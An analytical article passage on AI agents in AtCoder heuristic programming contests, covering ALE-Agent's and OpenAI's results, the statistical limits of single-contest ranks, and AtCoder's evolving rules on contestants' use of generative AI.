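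In AHC047, on 18 May 2025, ALE-Agent placed in the top 2%. Its program used simulated annealing and estimated the score with the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare events occur. The estimate was much faster than a full calculation, so the program could try more changes before the time limit. The agent also widened the program's range of neighbour moves, which helped lift it from 82nd place to 21st. This result fits the benchmark results, in which ALE-Agent did best on short contests and AI systems did especially well with annealing.

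By AHC058, on 14 December 2025, Sakana AI had changed both the models and the agent. The new version still wrote many programs at once, but it also summarized what it had learned from them and used the summaries in later attempts. According to Sakana AI, the agent called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 2,119 times. The run cost about $1,300 in total, including about $1,000 in API fees. On the benchmark, the earlier version had spent about $100 per problem on roughly 890 responses.

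The agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight into first place. It traded the lead with the contestant yosupo before taking it for good after about two and a half hours.

Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AHC and co-wrote the ALE-Bench paper, says the main difficulty in this contest was deciding which lines of machines to invest in to produce apples. An annealing program that changes one purchase at a time rarely escapes a poor overall plan, so the expected solution was to compare many rough plans first and then refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent's program instead used annealing moves that rebuilt large parts of the plan with a greedy method. This method also gave some value to machines that were not yet running when it chose purchases.

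The problem's writer, itigo, had expected LLMs to struggle because he thought a good greedy method would require insight from experiments. He did not find that insight in the agent's logs and thought people still did better on the greedy part. He was impressed by the annealing method, which the agent found after trying a vast number of variations. The win supports the earlier explanation that ALE-Agent gains much of its strength from trying far more programs than a person can.

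Sakana AI presents the result as proof that AI is capable of "original scientific discovery". Its program went beyond the solution the organizers had expected, which is impressive on a new problem. But yosupo's program also used large changes to escape poor plans, so a human contestant could come up with the general idea in the same four hours.

The cause of the improvement from 21st place to first is also unclear. The newer agent had stronger models, a larger budget and a way to carry lessons forward, and it faced a different problem. Sakana AI believes that the additional model calls, the expert knowledge in the prompts and the lessons carried forward all helped, but says it has not yet identified which elements contributed most.

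### The World Tour Finals

Anyone can enter an ordinary AHC, but only a small group of leading contestants can enter the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2,592 for ALE-Agent after AHC058, which would rank it 66th among active users. The finalist montplusa, who was sixth in the season's ranking, had a rating of 3,134 (AtCoder, 2026). A win at the finals is therefore stronger evidence of expert-level performance than a win in an open contest.

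The first final with an OpenAI system took place on 16 July 2025 and lasted ten hours (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). The contestants worked on one problem, and AtCoder ranked their last submissions on inputs it had not used for the provisional standings. The Decoder reports in *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* that the OpenAI system worked without human help.

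The system led for much of the day but lost to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for OpenAI, a margin of 9.5%. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. A long live contest tests people's stamina as well as their skill, while an AI system does not get tired.

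The 2026 final was longer. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) allow two days for one problem, with no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. If the AI system could work during the break, it gained up to ten hours that people needed for sleep. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the system and won the contest.

Nobody collected the prize, and OpenAI's system finished first by a wide margin, although the organizers had chosen a problem meant to favour people (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

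OpenAI also won the separate algorithm division in 2026, but that contest uses problems with exact solutions, so the win is not evidence about heuristic contests. During that division, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold and had no internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI may have used much the same system for the heuristic problem.

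OpenAI sponsored both finals, but AtCoder wrote the rules and judged the programs. AtCoder also announced the 2026 match in advance, so OpenAI could not have hidden a poor result.

### One contest against an average of 40

A live result covers only one problem. ALE-Agent's scores on the benchmark have a standard deviation of about 520 points across problems. If that spread is typical, an estimate of an agent's general level from one contest has a standard error of about 520 points, compared with about 82 for an average over 40 problems.

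Averaging the five live results would not solve this, because they come from different systems. A better test would enter the same agent, with a fixed budget, in every contest for a year. AtCoder planned 18 contests for 2025, enough to reduce the standard error to about 123 points, and every problem would be new. The agent would also have to compete in long contests, which last one to two weeks. All three ALE-Agent results in the table come from four-hour contests, and even the final lasted only two days.

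The organizers' choice of problem can also favour one side. They chose the 2026 final's problem to help human contestants, and tomerun said that one reason for choosing AHC060's problem was that LLMs are weak on the whole task. If organizers keep looking for problems that are hard for AI, an agent's live rank could fall even as the agent improves. The fixed set of 40 problems isn't affected by these choices, because its last contest took place in April 2025, before they were made.

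The value of a rank also depends on who enters. In AHC046, 154th place earned a performance of 1,915. In the earlier example of 1,000 equal contestants, the same place would earn only about 1,381. Announcements usually lead with the rank, but first place against 804 people in an open contest is a very different result from first place against a few elite finalists.

Repeated entries also make an eventual win more likely. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each contest has a 65% chance of winning at least one out of ten. Sakana AI entered ALE-Agent in contests regularly and acknowledges that AHC058 was its first win. The account's other results are public on AtCoder's website, which makes selective reporting easier to detect, but a headline about the win does not show how the agent usually performs. The rating of 2,592 reflects more contests, though it gives the best results the most weight.

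### AtCoder's rules on AI

The human competition has also changed, because many contestants now use AI. After ALE-Agent's first two live contests, AtCoder worked with Sakana AI on rules for using generative AI. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) applied these rules to all short and long heuristic contests from AHC049 onward.

Those rules, which AtCoder (2025) published in June of that year, banned scripts that generate many programs with AI and select among them. AtCoder worried that such methods would let people buy better results, especially in short contests, which leave little time to test ideas by hand. Contestants could still ask a chatbot for ideas, code or bug fixes.

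The people who competed against ALE-Agent in AHC058 could therefore use AI, but the rules barred them from the kind of automated search that ALE-Agent had special permission to use. This makes the contest a poor comparison of people and AI under equal conditions. Because they could use AI, the human contestants also differed from those in the oldest benchmark contests, who had no access to today's chatbots.

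The distinction between asking for help and automated search soon became hard to maintain. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some ordinary AI services had begun to test and improve programs repeatedly after a single standard prompt, so a contestant might break the rule without knowing it.

AtCoder then banned generative AI from short contests, starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026, with a few exceptions such as translation and approved code completion. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), the company explains that current systems can develop, write and improve solutions at a high level from the problem statement alone. The organizers' judgment agrees with the strong live results, but AtCoder gives no measurement to support it.

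For long contests, AtCoder plans one division without generative AI and another that assumes its use. In a survey, AtCoder also raised the possibility of banning or tightly limiting AI for contestants at onsite events such as the World Tour Finals. With two divisions, an agent's rank would depend partly on which one it is compared with. The first would show how the agent compares with people working largely without AI, and the second whether it can beat people who have AI tools of their own.
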